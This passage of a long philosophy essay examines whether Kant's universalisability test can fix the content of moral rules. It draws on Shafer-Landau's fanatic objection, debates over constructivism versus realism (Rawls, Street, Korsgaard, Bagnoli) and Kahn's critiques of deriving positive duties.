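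Even if we reject premise 3, premises 1 and 2, if true, imply that anyone who disobeys the principle is irrational, including the borrower and the gambler. Kant could still tell an amoralist who makes false promises that he is irrational, but he could not tell the Nazi the same.

However, the amoralist can dispute premise 2. He wants money and gets it by lying, which is inconsistent only if he also wills that everyone do the same, and he does not. Korsgaard insists that Kant does not claim immoral conduct is itself contradictory. If it were, the moral law would be analytic, or true by the meaning of its terms, but Kant thinks it is synthetic and needs further justification. On her account, the test is whether the reason embodied in a maxim is sufficient to justify the action.

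This gives the Kantian a way to defend premise 2. If the amoralist thinks that his need for money is a sufficient reason for a false promise, he must think it is sufficient for anyone else in his position. Hendricks similarly argues that a good reason for one person should be a good reason for all. The amoralist can agree with this and still resist. A chess player may think that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen, but still not want him to take it and try to prevent it. The amoralist can likewise grant that others have good reason to make false promises, and hope that they don't notice it. Getting from "everyone has this reason" to "I must be able to will that everyone act on it" requires the step that critics have found missing from Kant's derivation of the formula.

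This argument alone cannot settle whether immorality always involves irrationality. Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality* says that many consider this question among the deepest in moral philosophy, and that Kantians are supposed to answer yes and followers of David Hume no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kant was not mainly addressing a genuine moral sceptic, and that what he says would not satisfy one. If so, Shafer-Landau is asking for something that Kant may not have tried to provide, at least in the early parts of the *Groundwork*.

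The amoralist is also less relevant than the fanatic to whether universalisability can fix the content of moral rules. He could accept both halves of the principle, agree that false promises are wrong, and still ask why he should care. His challenge therefore doesn't depend on the test giving wrong answers. The fanatic cares a great deal about acting on principle, but the test gives the wrong answer about which one he should act on.

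### The principle of humanity

In chapter 12, Shafer-Landau turns to Kant's Formula of Humanity, which he calls the principle of humanity. It tells us to treat people always as ends, and never merely as means. This condemns the Nazi because he gives no weight to the lives of the people he kills, even though he would apply his maxim to everyone and would sacrifice himself. Oxford University Press's *Kantian Ethics*, a quiz for another of Shafer-Landau's textbooks, gives the fanatic as the case that the principle of humanity can explain and the principle of universalizability cannot.

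Kant believed that his formulas express the same law. If Shafer-Landau is right about the fanatic, they cannot be equivalent, since the universal-law formula allows an act that the Formula of Humanity forbids. A Kantian who wants to defend their equivalence must either show that the universal-law test rejects the Nazi's maxim or, as Sensen does, use the Formula of Humanity to interpret that test. The second option gives up the claim that universalisability is enough by itself, because the worth of persons then helps decide which maxims pass. Shafer-Landau also raises a related objection to constructivism in general.

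However, the principle of humanity does not cover all of the fanatic's victims if "humanity" has the sense that Shafer-Landau attributes to Kant. The quiz defines it as all and only those beings that possess autonomy and rationality. SuperSummary reports his objection that this leaves animals, infants and senile people outside the moral community. The Nazis murdered infants and people with severe mental disabilities. It would be strange to condemn them only for killing people who could reason, so the principle needs some extension before it gives the right verdict on the example used to support it.

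Shafer-Landau also finds the principle of humanity vague, since it is often unclear what treating someone as an end requires. Oxford University Press puts the criticism this way: there is no straightforward test for applying the principle. We don't need such a test to condemn genocide, but harder cases such as the death penalty show the problem. Kant held that a murderer who acted rationally deserves to die, and that punishing him as he deserves respects him as an autonomous person. An opponent of the death penalty can say that respecting the murderer means leaving him the chance to change, which rules out killing him. They may agree on every fact about the crime and the punishment, and both accept the principle, but they cannot tell from the words "as an end" which of them has applied it correctly.

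## Can a procedure free of moral assumptions yield moral rules?

The principle of humanity condemns the fanatic, but it starts from the claim that people matter. A Kantian might prefer to revise the universal-law test so that the fanatic's maxim fails, without adding moral claims to the test. In the second chapter of *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), Shafer-Landau gives a general reason to doubt that this can work.

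Shafer-Landau argues against constructivism, the view that the outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning fixes what is morally true, and that there are no moral truths apart from the procedure. Constructivists think the procedure makes actions right or wrong much as a lottery draw makes someone entitled to a prize. Nobody is entitled to the prize before the draw, and the winner becomes entitled to it because her ticket comes up. Shafer-Landau is a moral realist, so he thinks moral truths hold independently of any procedure and that good reasoning can at best discover them.

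### Shafer-Landau's dilemma

A constructivist has to specify the conditions under which the procedure runs, such as what the people in it know and care about. Shafer-Landau asks whether these starting conditions include moral constraints. Kawall (2005), reviewing the book, illustrates the choice with ideal observer theory, which says that an act is right if a suitably idealised spectator would approve of it.

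If we stipulate that the observer is benevolent and honest, he will probably approve of the right acts. But we gave him these traits because we already thought them good. Their goodness does not depend on his approval, so at least one moral truth exists independently of the procedure. This is realism about that truth, and the constructivist hoped to avoid realism.

Suppose instead that we give the observer no moral traits. Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, describes the philosopher Roderick Firth's imagined observer, who can picture every fact and consequence as vividly as if he were seeing it, and who feels no jealousy, self-love or personal hatred. Such a being might also feel no love, and look on a massacre with indifference. If he approved of it, we would conclude that the procedure was flawed rather than change our minds about massacres. Shafer-Landau makes the same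 point about racial segregation. To give up our deepest convictions because a procedure contradicted them, we would need to trust the procedure more than the convictions, which he thinks is very unlikely.

The lottery raises the same question. The winner is entitled to the prize only if the draw was fair, and that requirement does not come from the draw itself. If we drop the requirement and let the organiser pick his own ticket every time, the result entitles no one to the prize.

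Shafer-Landau's dilemma resembles one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. If they love it because it is pious, its piety does not depend on them. If their love makes it pious, their choice seems arbitrary, and they could have made cruelty pious by loving it. Walden (2015) explains in *The Euthyphro Dilemma* why neither answer satisfies us about morality. We want morality to be humane, meaning based in human life and within our reach, but also aspirational, meaning more than our own opinions. His solution is a procedure of construction that never finishes, so there is always more to moral truth than people have accepted so far. But even an endless procedure needs starting conditions, and Shafer-Landau can raise his dilemma about them too.

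The universal-law test starts from the formula, the agent's maxim and facts about how people would respond. If we add no moral premise, the fanatic's maxim passes, and so does the maxim of the stranger who rescues one of two drowning children and goes home. If we add the premise that everyone's life counts equally, the fanatic's maxim fails, but that premise does not come from the test.

The dilemma shows only that we cannot assume a procedure without moral constraints will give right results, not that it must give wrong ones. Some procedures of this kind work well, such as letting one child cut a cake and the other choose first. The instructions include nothing about fairness, but if both children want as much cake as possible, they will probably end up with equal shares. Someone could try to show that the universal-law test is reliable in the same way. But a parent who recommends the cake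 rule already knows what a fair division is. The shares are fair because they are equal, and the rule is just a good way to make them equal.

### Right verdicts and good explanations

The cake rule gives the right result without explaining why it is right. We can therefore ask whether the universal-law test condemns all and only the wrong maxims, and whether those maxims are wrong *because* they fail it. A constructivist must answer yes to both questions. A realist could accept the test as a reliable guide and still think that acts are wrong for some other reason.

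Kausar notes that Kant expected the categorical imperative to show both what our duties are and why they bind us, and that Hegel thought it could do neither. The argument about deposits mostly concerned what our duties are. The philosopher Robert Stern draws from Hegel a dilemma about why failing the test matters. If the test is purely formal, a man who finds that his plan would not work if everyone adopted it can reasonably ask why that shows it would be wrong to carry it out. If we answer by appealing to fairness, then the unfairness makes the act wrong and the test only detects it.

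The maxim of the tennis player who relies on empty courts fails the practical version of the test, as the borrower's does, but only the borrower does anything wrong. Failing the test therefore cannot fully explain why his act is wrong, and the obvious addition is that he deceives the lender. A Kantian can correct the verdict on the tennis player by rewording her maxim so that it passes, but must still explain why a self-defeating plan is a *moral* fault in the borrower.

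Stern's problem would remain even if the test gave the right verdict in every case. Shafer-Landau's dilemma combines this problem with one about verdicts. He objects that a procedure that starts without moral constraints may give wrong verdicts, and that one that starts with them cannot explain the moral truths it started from. A reply can answer one of these objections without answering the other.

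Agreement about verdicts would not settle the dispute between realists and constructivists. *Rationalist realism and constructivist accounts of morality* argues that rationalists such as Shafer-Landau are committed to necessarily true "if and only if" claims that connect morality with reasons and mention people's responses. But such claims leave open which side explains the other. A realist and a constructivist could both accept that an act is wrong if and only if every fully rational agent would reject it, and still disagree about whether the rejection makes the act wrong or the wrongness explains the rejection.

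### Rawls lays out the procedure

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory in lectures he published in 1980. His best-known procedure is the original position, in which free and equal citizens agree on principles of justice without knowing who they are or what they care about most. A person who does not know his race, for example, has a strong reason to reject segregation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* quotes Rawls's claim that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure as a whole, so the citizens are not discovering facts that already existed.

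But Rawls thought that some of morality does not come out of a procedure. On his reading of Kant, we lay out the procedure itself rather than construct it. Its steps express how people already reason when they regard themselves and others as free, equal and reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) gives his answer to the worry that Kant seems to know what moral reflection will produce before he has done any. Rawls replies that constructivism is a view about what the soundest moral doctrine would look like after we had reflected properly and laid it out. He adds that we can check the result against ordinary moral experience. Kant held that we are immediately conscious of the moral law, which he called the "fact of reason", and Rawls takes this to show that what practical reason requires agrees with what people already recognise as their duty.

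This is a good answer to the objection about verdicts. Rawls could revise the procedure if a version of it permitted segregation, or revise a conviction that conflicted with a procedure that had a great deal of other support. He therefore does not have to claim in advance that we should trust the procedure more than our deepest convictions. Shafer-Landau might even accept this method, since according to Mitchell he treats those convictions as defaults that we can overturn for very good reasons.

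Rawls has more difficulty with the objection about explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* describes his conjecture as the claim that certain principles are sound *because* we can represent them as the outcome of the procedure. This is plausible for a principle about how to distribute income, but much less plausible for the equality of citizens, because that equality is one of the reasons the procedure hides their identities from them.

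Sharon Street argues that Rawls's procedure presupposes the value of freedom and equality, so he explains some values by others that he leaves unexplained. She calls this *restricted* constructivism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a restricted constructivist can be a realist about the values he starts from. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and he seems to be a realist about the reasons people have for rejecting principles.

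Rawls need not have minded this criticism, because he later presented his constructivism as a political doctrine that takes no side on the nature of moral truth. It matters more to a Kantian who thinks universalisability alone fixes the content of moral rules. If the procedure works only because we start by treating people as free and equal, it has a moral input. (Rawls also builds further content into his own version of Kant's test.)

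### Constructing reasons from what each person values

Street instead proposes a thoroughgoing constructivism that favours no particular values at the start. On her view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from what that person already values. In the version Mitchell adopts, what follows depends only on logic, means–end reasoning and the relevant facts. Philosophers call Street's view Humean constructivism because it allows people who begin with very different values to end up with different reasons. Street accepts the unwelcome consequence that the Roman emperor Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people if he valued it above everything else and all his attitudes were coherent.

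Mitchell defends Humean constructivism in reply to Shafer-Landau. He concedes that its starting conditions contain no moral constraints, but argues that the results are less alarming than Shafer-Landau supposes.

Mitchell asks what makes a moral conviction deep and settled. Shafer-Landau does not say that such convictions are self-certifying, so Mitchell infers that a conviction counts as settled when nearly everyone holds it with great confidence. Whether people hold it that way depends on what they happen to value. Mitchell thinks that if Shafer-Landau can let people's actual attitudes determine which convictions we should rely on, he should be less shocked that their attitudes determine what reasons they have.

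Shafer-Landau can reply that we may use people's agreement to find a truth without supposing that their agreement makes it true. A student might reasonably trust what nearly all geologists say about the age of a rock, but the rock's age does not depend on what they say. Mitchell grants that Shafer-Landau's position is not contradictory, and says he is only pointing out an asymmetry. The asymmetry may be smaller than Mitchell thinks. Kawall reports that Shafer-Landau argues later in the same book that some moral principles are self-evident, such as the principle that it is wrong to cause someone pain simply for one's own pleasure, and whether a principle is self-evident does not depend on how many people accept it.

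Mitchell also compares each of our value judgments to a vote. If 99 per cent of a community judge that beating one's children is wrong, nearly all of them will have a reason not to do it. He therefore expects constructivism to preserve most of our central moral convictions. He sees no need to exclude a Nazi's votes in advance, because other people can outvote the Nazi.

The comparison with voting fails for the fanatic, the case that matters most. Mitchell acknowledges that each person votes only on his own reasons, so the fanatic's neighbours cannot outvote him. If he is coherent and has his facts right, he may have no reason to spare his victims, even if everyone else in the country has one. Kantians cannot accept this, because they think moral rules bind people whatever they value.

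Humean constructivism does better at explaining why a person's reasons matter to her. Mitchell describes a teacher, Charmian, who gives money to a charity that claims to rescue abused children. Its director is in fact an abuser who uses the money to harm more children, so Charmian has a reason to stop giving, although she does not know it. If she found out, she would hardly ask why this reason should matter to her, because it comes from her own concern for children. A procedure without moral premises can therefore show someone that she is mistaken about what to do and explain why she should care, but only if she already has suitable values.

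### What every agent must value

Korsgaard agrees that a constructivist should not start from particular moral values, but she thinks that anyone who reasons correctly, even Caligula, will reach the same moral rules. She calls her view procedural realism, on which moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for answering them. Ordinary realists hold instead that a procedure is correct because it leads us to truths that exist independently of it.

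Korsgaard argues that a procedure is correct because anyone who acts at all is already committed to it. A house has to provide shelter, and someone who asks why a house should keep the rain out has not understood what a house is. Similarly, she thinks that to be an agent is to bring things about by governing oneself. The hypothetical imperative is the standard for bringing things about and the categorical imperative is the standard for governing oneself, so both standards come from agency itself.

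Her best-known argument from agency to morality runs roughly as follows:

1. When we deliberate, we treat the ends we rationally choose as worth pursuing.
2. In doing so, we treat our own capacity for rational choice as the source of their value.
3. We must therefore value this capacity, which Kant calls humanity, in ourselves.
4. Other people have the same capacity, so we must value it in them too, or be inconsistent.

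If the argument works, it answers both of Shafer-Landau's objections. The starting conditions include only what agency involves, and so no moral premise, but they still ensure that the resulting rules respect other people. The fanatic would be mistaken by his own standards, even if he never realised it.

Critics have attacked the move from line 2 to line 3 because a thing can be a condition of value without having value itself. A bandage is useful only because somebody has a wound, but the wound is not valuable. Korsgaard replies that the principles we need are constitutive of the activity of choosing, so we do not have to establish each condition's value by finding a further condition. Even if she is right, line 4 is still difficult, since the fanatic may value his own capacity for choice because it is *his* and see his victims' capacity as an obstacle. *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*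 (Samuel 2022) quotes Korsgaard's remark that if reasons were essentially private, consistency would not force her to take anyone else's into account. She therefore needs reasons to be public, so that one person's reasons make a claim on others, but the fanatic denies that his victims' reasons make a claim on him. Several critics conclude that her argument assumes the value of humanity from the beginning.

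Samuel describes a near-consensus that no substantive morality follows from a conception of agency that assumes little enough to be uncontroversial. He also doubts that particular moral rules can be derived this way, but he thinks the critics have misunderstood the purpose of Kantian constructivism, which is to explain how morality binds us. If the wrongness of lying were just another fact, like one about numbers, a person could know it and still wonder what it had to do with her. Korsgaard avoids this problem by arguing that morality is part of what it is to act.

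This gives Korsgaard an answer to Stern's question about why failing a formal test should matter. Someone whose maxim fails would be doing badly at something she is already trying to do. David Enoch objects that a person might not care whether she counts as an agent. Korsgaard's defenders reply that nobody can opt out, since even asking for a reason to be an agent is an exercise of agency. Enoch answers that being unable to opt out gives us no reason to follow the standards of agency. His answer is persuasive, because we may have no reason to do an unavoidable activity well. A conscript cannot leave the army, but it does not follow that he has any reason to be a good soldier. Korsgaard's defenders can say that the conscript is still free to reject the army's standards by appealing to others, whereas nobody can reject the standards of reasoning without using them. That seems right for very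 basic standards such as consistency, but it is much less clear that respect for other people is one of them.

### Rules of reasoning and moral premises

Carla Bagnoli tries to show that a procedure can have constraints of its own without making constructivism a form of realism. In *Starting Points* (2014), she replies to G. A. Cohen and Joseph Raz, who had objected, much as Shafer-Landau did, that constructivists rely on elements they have not constructed. She accepts that they do, but says their conception of rational agency is only a starting point for justifying moral rules, not a foundation for them. The norms that govern the reasoning are formal and constitutive, meaning they set out how to reason without specifying what is good.

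A rule of inference is not a premise of an argument that uses it. Similarly, O'Neill holds that reasoning must be law-like so that other people can follow it, and this requirement governs moral argument without being a moral claim. If all the constraints on the procedure are like this, Shafer-Landau is wrong to infer that constraints the procedure doesn't construct commit us to moral truths independent of it.

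Shafer-Landau also cannot fairly complain that constructivists leave their basic standards without a deeper justification. O'Neill argues that any defence of our most fundamental standards of reasoning must use those standards, and so must be circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shafer-Landau himself takes certain facts simply to be reasons, and does not expect any illuminating explanation of why they are.

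Bagnoli has a good reply to the charge that constructivism is realism in disguise, but it makes the objection about verdicts more pressing, since the fanatic can follow every rule of inference. Bagnoli writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia that most Kantians do not think bare rationality can produce moral obligations by itself, or that constitutive norms are enough for a complete system of duties.

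She also considers the objection that Kantian constructivism must presuppose the value of humanity, and replies with an account of respect and mutual recognition that she calls dialogical. The idea is attractive because we cannot sincerely offer someone reasons while treating her as incapable of judging them. But the fanatic offers his reasons to other Nazis, whom he may treat with perfect respect, and not to his victims. To show that he must also justify himself to the people he means to kill, we need a claim about who is entitled to a justification, and this looks like a moral assumption even if we call it a condition of reasoning.

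Some interpreters of Kant, including Stephen Engstrom and Sensen, limit constructivism to the authority of moral laws. On their reading, the activity of reason explains why moral laws bind finite beings like us, but does not construct the content of those laws. This could answer Stern's question about why a moral requirement has authority. It also means that explaining why a rule against killing binds the fanatic would not show that there is such a rule.

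## What do Kantians add to the test?

Even if the universal-law test sorted every maxim correctly, it would leave out part of morality. The test shows only whether people may act on a maxim, but morality also requires them to do things, such as help others. Many Kantians accept that they must add either a better way of using the test or a further principle.

The simplest addition would be to say that every maxim that passes the test is obligatory. Some readers, going back at least to Fichte, have thought Kant held this view. Samuel Kahn replies in *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations* that Kant tells us to act *only* on universalisable maxims, not on all of them. Kant also mocked the "fantastically virtuous" person who thinks it matters morally whether he eats meat or fish. In *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant’s Universalizability Tests*, Kahn adds the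 example of a maxim of sometimes setting the thermostat to a given temperature. If this maxim passes for every whole number from 55 to 85, and every maxim that passes is obligatory, we would have 31 separate duties to set the thermostat.

Patricia Kitcher suggests looking at the form of the maxim. If "I will help if I like" passes the test, people may help, but if "I will help" passes, they must. Kahn objects that when "I will help" passes, we know only that people are permitted to adopt it. Someone who is also permitted not to adopt it has no obligation to help.

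### A maxim and its contrary

O'Neill proposed testing maxims in pairs. As Kahn explains in *On the Expressive Limits of Kant’s Universalizability Tests*, she turns "I will do A if B" into "everyone will do A if B", and treats this as something that happens by a law of nature. Two maxims are *contraries* if their universal versions cannot both be true, though both may be false. Testing a maxim and its contrary can have three outcomes:

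1. If the maxim passes and its contrary fails, acting on the maxim is obligatory and acting on the contrary is forbidden.
2. If both pass, acting on either is merely permissible, meaning allowed but not required.
3. If both fail, acting on either is again merely permissible.

The prosperous man's maxim of never helping anyone fails, and its contrary, helping others, passes. By outcome 1 he has a duty to help.

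Outcome 3 looks odd because the test is supposed to forbid whatever fails it. O'Neill included it for cases like the toy-train collector, who buys clockwork trains but never sells them. The contrary is to sell them but never buy them. Neither policy could be a universal law, yet both seem harmless.

Kahn objects that a maxim has more than one contrary. To adapt one of his examples, suppose the prosperous man is considering these maxims:

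- to help people in need and to buy clockwork trains;
- to help people in need and never to buy clockwork trains;
- never to help anyone.

He cannot adopt any two of them together, so each is a contrary of the others. The two maxims that include helping pass, and the maxim of never helping fails. If we pair the first maxim, helping and buying trains, with never helping, by outcome 1 he must help and buy trains. If we pair the first maxim with helping and not buying trains, by outcome 2 he may do either. So the same maxim is both obligatory and merely permissible.

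We could change outcome 2 to say that both maxims are permissible, which leaves open whether one is also obligatory. This removes the contradiction but leaves the man with incompatible duties. Both maxims that include helping are obligatory when we pair each with the maxim of never helping, so he must buy clockwork trains and must also never buy any.

Outcome 3 has a similar problem. Never helping anyone and helping white supremacists to kill people are contraries, and both fail, so O'Neill's rule makes both merely permissible. But either one is forbidden if we pair it with helping the intended victims to survive. Kahn considers the alternative that when both maxims fail, both are forbidden. Then the collector acts wrongly, although he may buy trains and may refrain from selling them. We would have to give up the principle that if a person may do each of two things, he may do both. That principle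 is doubtful anyway, since I may promise you my car for the weekend or promise it to your brother, but I may not do both. Still, the collector's case is a poor reason to give it up, because he seems to do nothing wrong.

A safer rule is that a maxim is obligatory only if it passes and *all* its contraries fail. This avoids the contradictions, but every maxim has infinitely many contraries, so nobody could finish testing them.

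### Rejecting help and neglecting it

Herman, Korsgaard and Paul Guyer instead derive duties from a maxim's contradictory or opposite. *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* (2017), also by Kahn, sets out the argument. Its premise is that everyone has exactly one of two maxims, "never to help anyone" or "sometimes to help some others". If the test forbids the first, everyone must adopt the second.

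Kahn denies that everyone has either a maxim of doing something or a maxim of not doing it, because people have no principles about most of the things they never do. Nobody floats off the floor, but hardly anyone has a maxim of not doing so. Similarly, the maxim of driving into pedestrians is forbidden to everyone, but it would be absurd to say that Neanderthals had a duty to adopt a maxim of not driving into them.

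A Kantian can avoid this by limiting the argument to people who are deliberating. Someone deciding whether to help has to settle the matter, and the test rules out never helping. Kahn answers with the case of someone wondering whether to help at a soup kitchen. She could resolve to help sometimes, or at weekends, or when a friend can come too. All these maxims seem permissible, so none is obligatory. He thinks this is true of every choice, because a permissible action always has some more specific description under which it is also permissible. So even someone who could test infinitely many maxims would find no obligatory one.

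This argument against a duty to help seems too quick. Helping at weekends and helping with a friend are both ways of helping, and Kant says the duty leaves people latitude about how to fulfil it. Kahn defines a positive duty as a duty to adopt one particular maxim, but he allows in *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* that the test might at best require a person to adopt some maxim from a set. If every maxim in the set involved helping somebody at some time, most people would call that requirement a duty to help.

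The test may also fail to rule out other ways of not helping. Kahn thinks that a maxim of never helping at inefficient soup kitchens is probably permissible too, and a person who adopts it has not decided to help anywhere else. Or suppose the prosperous man is so absorbed in his business that he never thinks about other people's needs. He has no maxim of indifference for the test to reject, but he helps no more people than someone who has one. Korsgaard concedes, in a passage that Kahn quotes, that Kant's argument does not show a moral failing in someone who "merely unthinkingly neglected rather than rejected" such ends.

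The test can therefore forbid the prosperous man from deciding never to help, but it cannot require him to think about helping. Kahn suggests that this may be all we need from it. But this is not enough if universalisability is supposed to fix the content of moral rules, because a rule of helping others should apply to people who neglect to help as well as people who refuse.

### Treating people as ends

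Allen Wood concludes that Kant never meant the Formula of Universal Law to stand alone. According to *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant’s Universalizability Tests*, he regards it as a provisional statement of the categorical imperative, partly because it cannot produce positive duties in general. On this view, critics who attack only the universal-law test are attacking an unfinished theory. Mark Timmons likewise thinks we can work out which actions are obligatory by using the test with the Formula of Humanity.

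Kant's later work gives Wood some support. Freyenhagen observes that when Kant argues for specific ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he makes little use of the universal-law formula but repeatedly appeals to the Formula of Humanity. Kant condemns suicide, lying and false humility there because they treat the humanity in one's own person as a mere means, without needing to ask what would happen if everyone did these things.

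Reath, in *Contemporary Kantian Ethics*, points out that respecting humanity, the capacity for autonomous choice, must involve more than not using people, since we harmlessly use one another's services all the time. He says philosophers now widely understand the formula of humanity as an ideal of justifiability to others. We should act on principles that the people affected could freely endorse as self-governing agents, which gives each of them a hypothetical veto over how others treat them. Suppose someone could advance her career by a deception that would ruin a colleague's prospects. He could not be expected to accept this way of pursuing her ends, so the benefit to her does not count as a reason for the deception, and we do not weigh it against the harm to him.

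On this interpretation, the Formula of Humanity can distinguish cases that the universal-law test treats alike. A lender can object to a false promise, but churchgoers have no complaint against someone who plays tennis while the courts are empty, and we can reach this verdict without rewording the tennis player's maxim. The formula also applies to the man who neglects others without thinking. Reath derives duties of beneficence and mutual aid from the fact that people depend on one another to develop and use their rational capacities. Someone in urgent need can reasonably object to being ignored, whether or not the person ignoring him has a policy of doing so.

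All of this relies on a moral assumption. Reath says we cannot expect others to accept our principles unless those principles recognise everyone's equal moral standing and give adequate weight to their fundamental interests. The fanatic denies that his victims have equal standing, so he will not care what they could reasonably accept.

Kantians also add a moral assumption when they decide whom the formula protects. Reath includes children because childhood is a stage in a life that normally leads to autonomy. He reports that most Kantians include people with severe mental disabilities because these people belong to a species whose members normally have rational capacity. This would protect the victims whom Shafer-Landau's version of the formula left out. But respect for a capacity does not by itself imply respect for those who lack it, so the rule about species needs its own defence.

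The Formula of Humanity is also hard to apply, as Shafer-Landau complained. The clerk who swears falsely to forge exit papers deceives the officials he works for. We might say that people who hunt refugees cannot reasonably object to being deceived. But Korsgaard thinks the formula forbids lying even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is.

### Ends that everyone must have

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that everyone must adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. On this view, the neglectful man goes wrong because he lacks an end he ought to have, even if all his maxims pass the test.

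Perfecting oneself means protecting and developing one's capacities. Freyenhagen reconstructs the argument for it from the Formula of Humanity: if the capacity for autonomous choice is an end for everyone, so is whatever makes that capacity possible. The argument also needs very general facts, such as that people are born with undeveloped abilities and can be injured. It is a better argument against neglecting one's talents than the one in the *Groundwork*, but it works only if we already accept that humanity is an end. Kant denies that other people's perfection is also an obligatory end, because perfecting oneself involves choosing one's own ends in the light of duty, and nobody can do that for someone else.

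Kant's argument for the happiness of others relies more on the universal-law formula. Everyone naturally seeks their own happiness. I can will this maxim of self-love as a universal law only if I also make other people's happiness one of my ends. I have no duty to promote my own happiness, because I would do that anyway. If the argument works, it derives a positive duty from universalisation and one fact about human nature, which Hegel said could not be done.

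Wood thinks the duty to promote everyone's happiness is the only positive duty that the universal-law formula can produce, because happiness is the only end that people cannot give up. A person could avoid the duty to promote any other end for everyone by giving up that end himself.

Kahn objects that universalising an end does not mean promoting it for everybody. A woman who wants to become a professor only has to ask whether everyone could have the same ambition for themselves. She does not have to either give up her ambition or try to make everyone a professor. If *Pxy* means "*x* promotes *y*'s happiness", then universalising a maxim of promoting one's own happiness gives ∀*x* *Pxx*, where all people promote their own. Kant's duty requires ∀*x*∀*y* *Pxy*, where everyone promotes everyone's happiness, and this does not follow from ∀*x* *Pxx*.

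A Kantian can answer that happiness differs from being a professor, because nobody can be sure of achieving it without help. But this only takes us back to Kant's argument about the prosperous man, which rules out only refusing to help. Kahn suggests a more modest end, the happiness of one's friends and family. A person with this end need not have any policy about strangers. If we say that he may adopt it only as part of a wider concern for everybody, then, as Kahn points out, we are judging the end by its place among his other ends and not by universalising it.

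Hegelians object instead that obligatory ends are too general to guide anyone. Freyenhagen notes that respect for others takes different forms in twelfth-century Japan and modern Sweden, and that the duty to help depends on institutions. If the state already redistributes money to people in need, a citizen may have done his duty by paying taxes, or he may also owe something to charity. Kantians reply that the duty is the same everywhere and only its application changes. Herman calls the knowledge needed to apply it "middle theory", which includes facts about the particular society.

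Factual input of this sort is not a problem for Kant's view. But Hegelians suspect that Kantians rely on the customs around them to arrive at specific rules. In the taxpayer's case, the facts can show which needs the state has left unmet, but not how much of his remaining income he should give away. If he settles the amount by copying decent people in his town, he has not derived it from the categorical imperative.

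### Rawls's version of the test

In his lectures on Kant, Rawls adds conditions to the last step of the test, where the agent asks whether he could will the world his maxim would produce. He adds them to deal with a difficulty in Kant's argument about helping. A law of indifference may conflict with what the prosperous man wants, but so may a law of mutual aid, since mutual aid would sometimes require him to help when he would rather not. If any such conflict rules out a law, he cannot will either law.

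Rawls answers that we need a conception of *true human needs*, the things people require whatever their desires. The prosperous man loses some time and money under a law of mutual aid, but under a law of indifference he might lose what he needs to live. When he compares the two worlds in terms of needs, he can will only the law of mutual aid.

Rawls also limits the information the agent may use. The agent must ignore individuals' particular characteristics and ends, including his own, and reason as if he did not know what place he would have in the world he is considering. Rawls thinks Kant may have assumed something like this. In describing an ideal community of rational beings, Kant says we should abstract from their personal differences and from the content of their private ends (4:433).

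These conditions make the test much stronger. The Nazi can no longer rely on knowing his own ancestry, so he has to consider a world where he may be one of the victims. An earlier argument of this kind also ruled out killing in self-defence, because attackers want to survive too. Rawls's version can avoid that result by comparing worlds. Someone who did not know his place would have good reason to prefer a world where people may defend themselves to one where they may not. The same comparison counts against Forschler's man who kills only when he rolls six sixes, since even a small risk of being murdered is not worth the occasional chance to profit from murder.

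Rawls's conditions do not resolve the case of the stranger who rescues one of two drowning children and goes home. His maxim goes wrong only when someone else fails to help, and the conditions leave in place the assumption that everyone complies.

The idea of true human needs is partly factual, because we can discover what people need to survive and to act. It is less clear that facts alone can justify ranking one person's need above another person's wish. The limits on information are more clearly a moral assumption. If the prosperous man is confident that he will remain rich and healthy, he would be imprudent to ignore this when deciding which law suits him. The only reason for him to ignore it is that his good luck does not make his interests more important than other people's. Rawls would accept this, but the fanatic would ask why he must reason as if he might have been somebody else.

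### Are the formulas one law?

Kant says at 4:436 that his formulas are at bottom formulas of the same law. He explains that the variations bring an idea of reason closer to intuition and feeling. He adds that we do better to use the universal formula when we judge actions, which seems to count against Wood's view that the universal-law formula is only provisional. Wood replies that Kant means a later formula, the principle of autonomy, which presents the will as giving itself universal laws.

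If "the very same law" means that the formulas give the same verdict on every maxim, the fanatic and the tennis player both count against Kant. The tennis player may fail the universal-law test but treats nobody merely as a means. A Kantian can reply that we have misread one of the formulas. But if they are equivalent, the universal-law formula must already contain everything that the Formula of Humanity requires, including equal standing and a duty to help. We should then be able to derive these by universalising maxims, and the attempts with contraries, contradictories and ends have not succeeded. If the formulas are not equivalent, and we need the Formula of Humanity to get the right verdicts, then the form of a law is not enough to fix the content of moral rules.

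Reath's wording of the universal-law formula brings it closer to the Formula of Humanity. In his version, we ask whether a principle is rationally willed as universal law "for agents with autonomy". If this means that all the agents under the law must be able to will it, not just the person testing his maxim, then the fanatic's maxim fails, because his victims cannot will that he kill them. The two formulas then require nearly the same thing. But the formula at 4:421 covers only what the agent himself can will. To require that others can will it too, we have to assume that their wills count as much as his, which is what the Formula of Humanity was supposed to add.

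The dilemma that Robert Stern draws from Hegel also applies to a Kantian who falls back on the Formula of Humanity. If the false promise is wrong because the borrower uses the lender merely as a means, then the universal-law test at best detects the wrong and does not explain it. A Hegelian can say that the Kantian has now supplied the moral premise that Hegel thought the test needed.

Kantians answer that nobody has to bring in this premise from outside, because reason itself establishes that humanity is an end. Freyenhagen gives an argument from the *Groundwork*, which runs roughly as follows:

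1. A categorical imperative must set aside the ends that people merely happen to have, but not ends that hold for every rational being.
2. If anything has absolute worth, it is an end for every rational being.
3. Only a good will has absolute worth.
4. A good will must be capable of autonomous choice.
5. So the capacity for autonomous choice, which Kant calls humanity, is an end for every rational being.

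This argument has an advantage over Korsgaard's because it does not start from the value an agent places on his own humanity. If humanity has absolute worth, the fanatic's victims have that worth no matter what the fanatic values.

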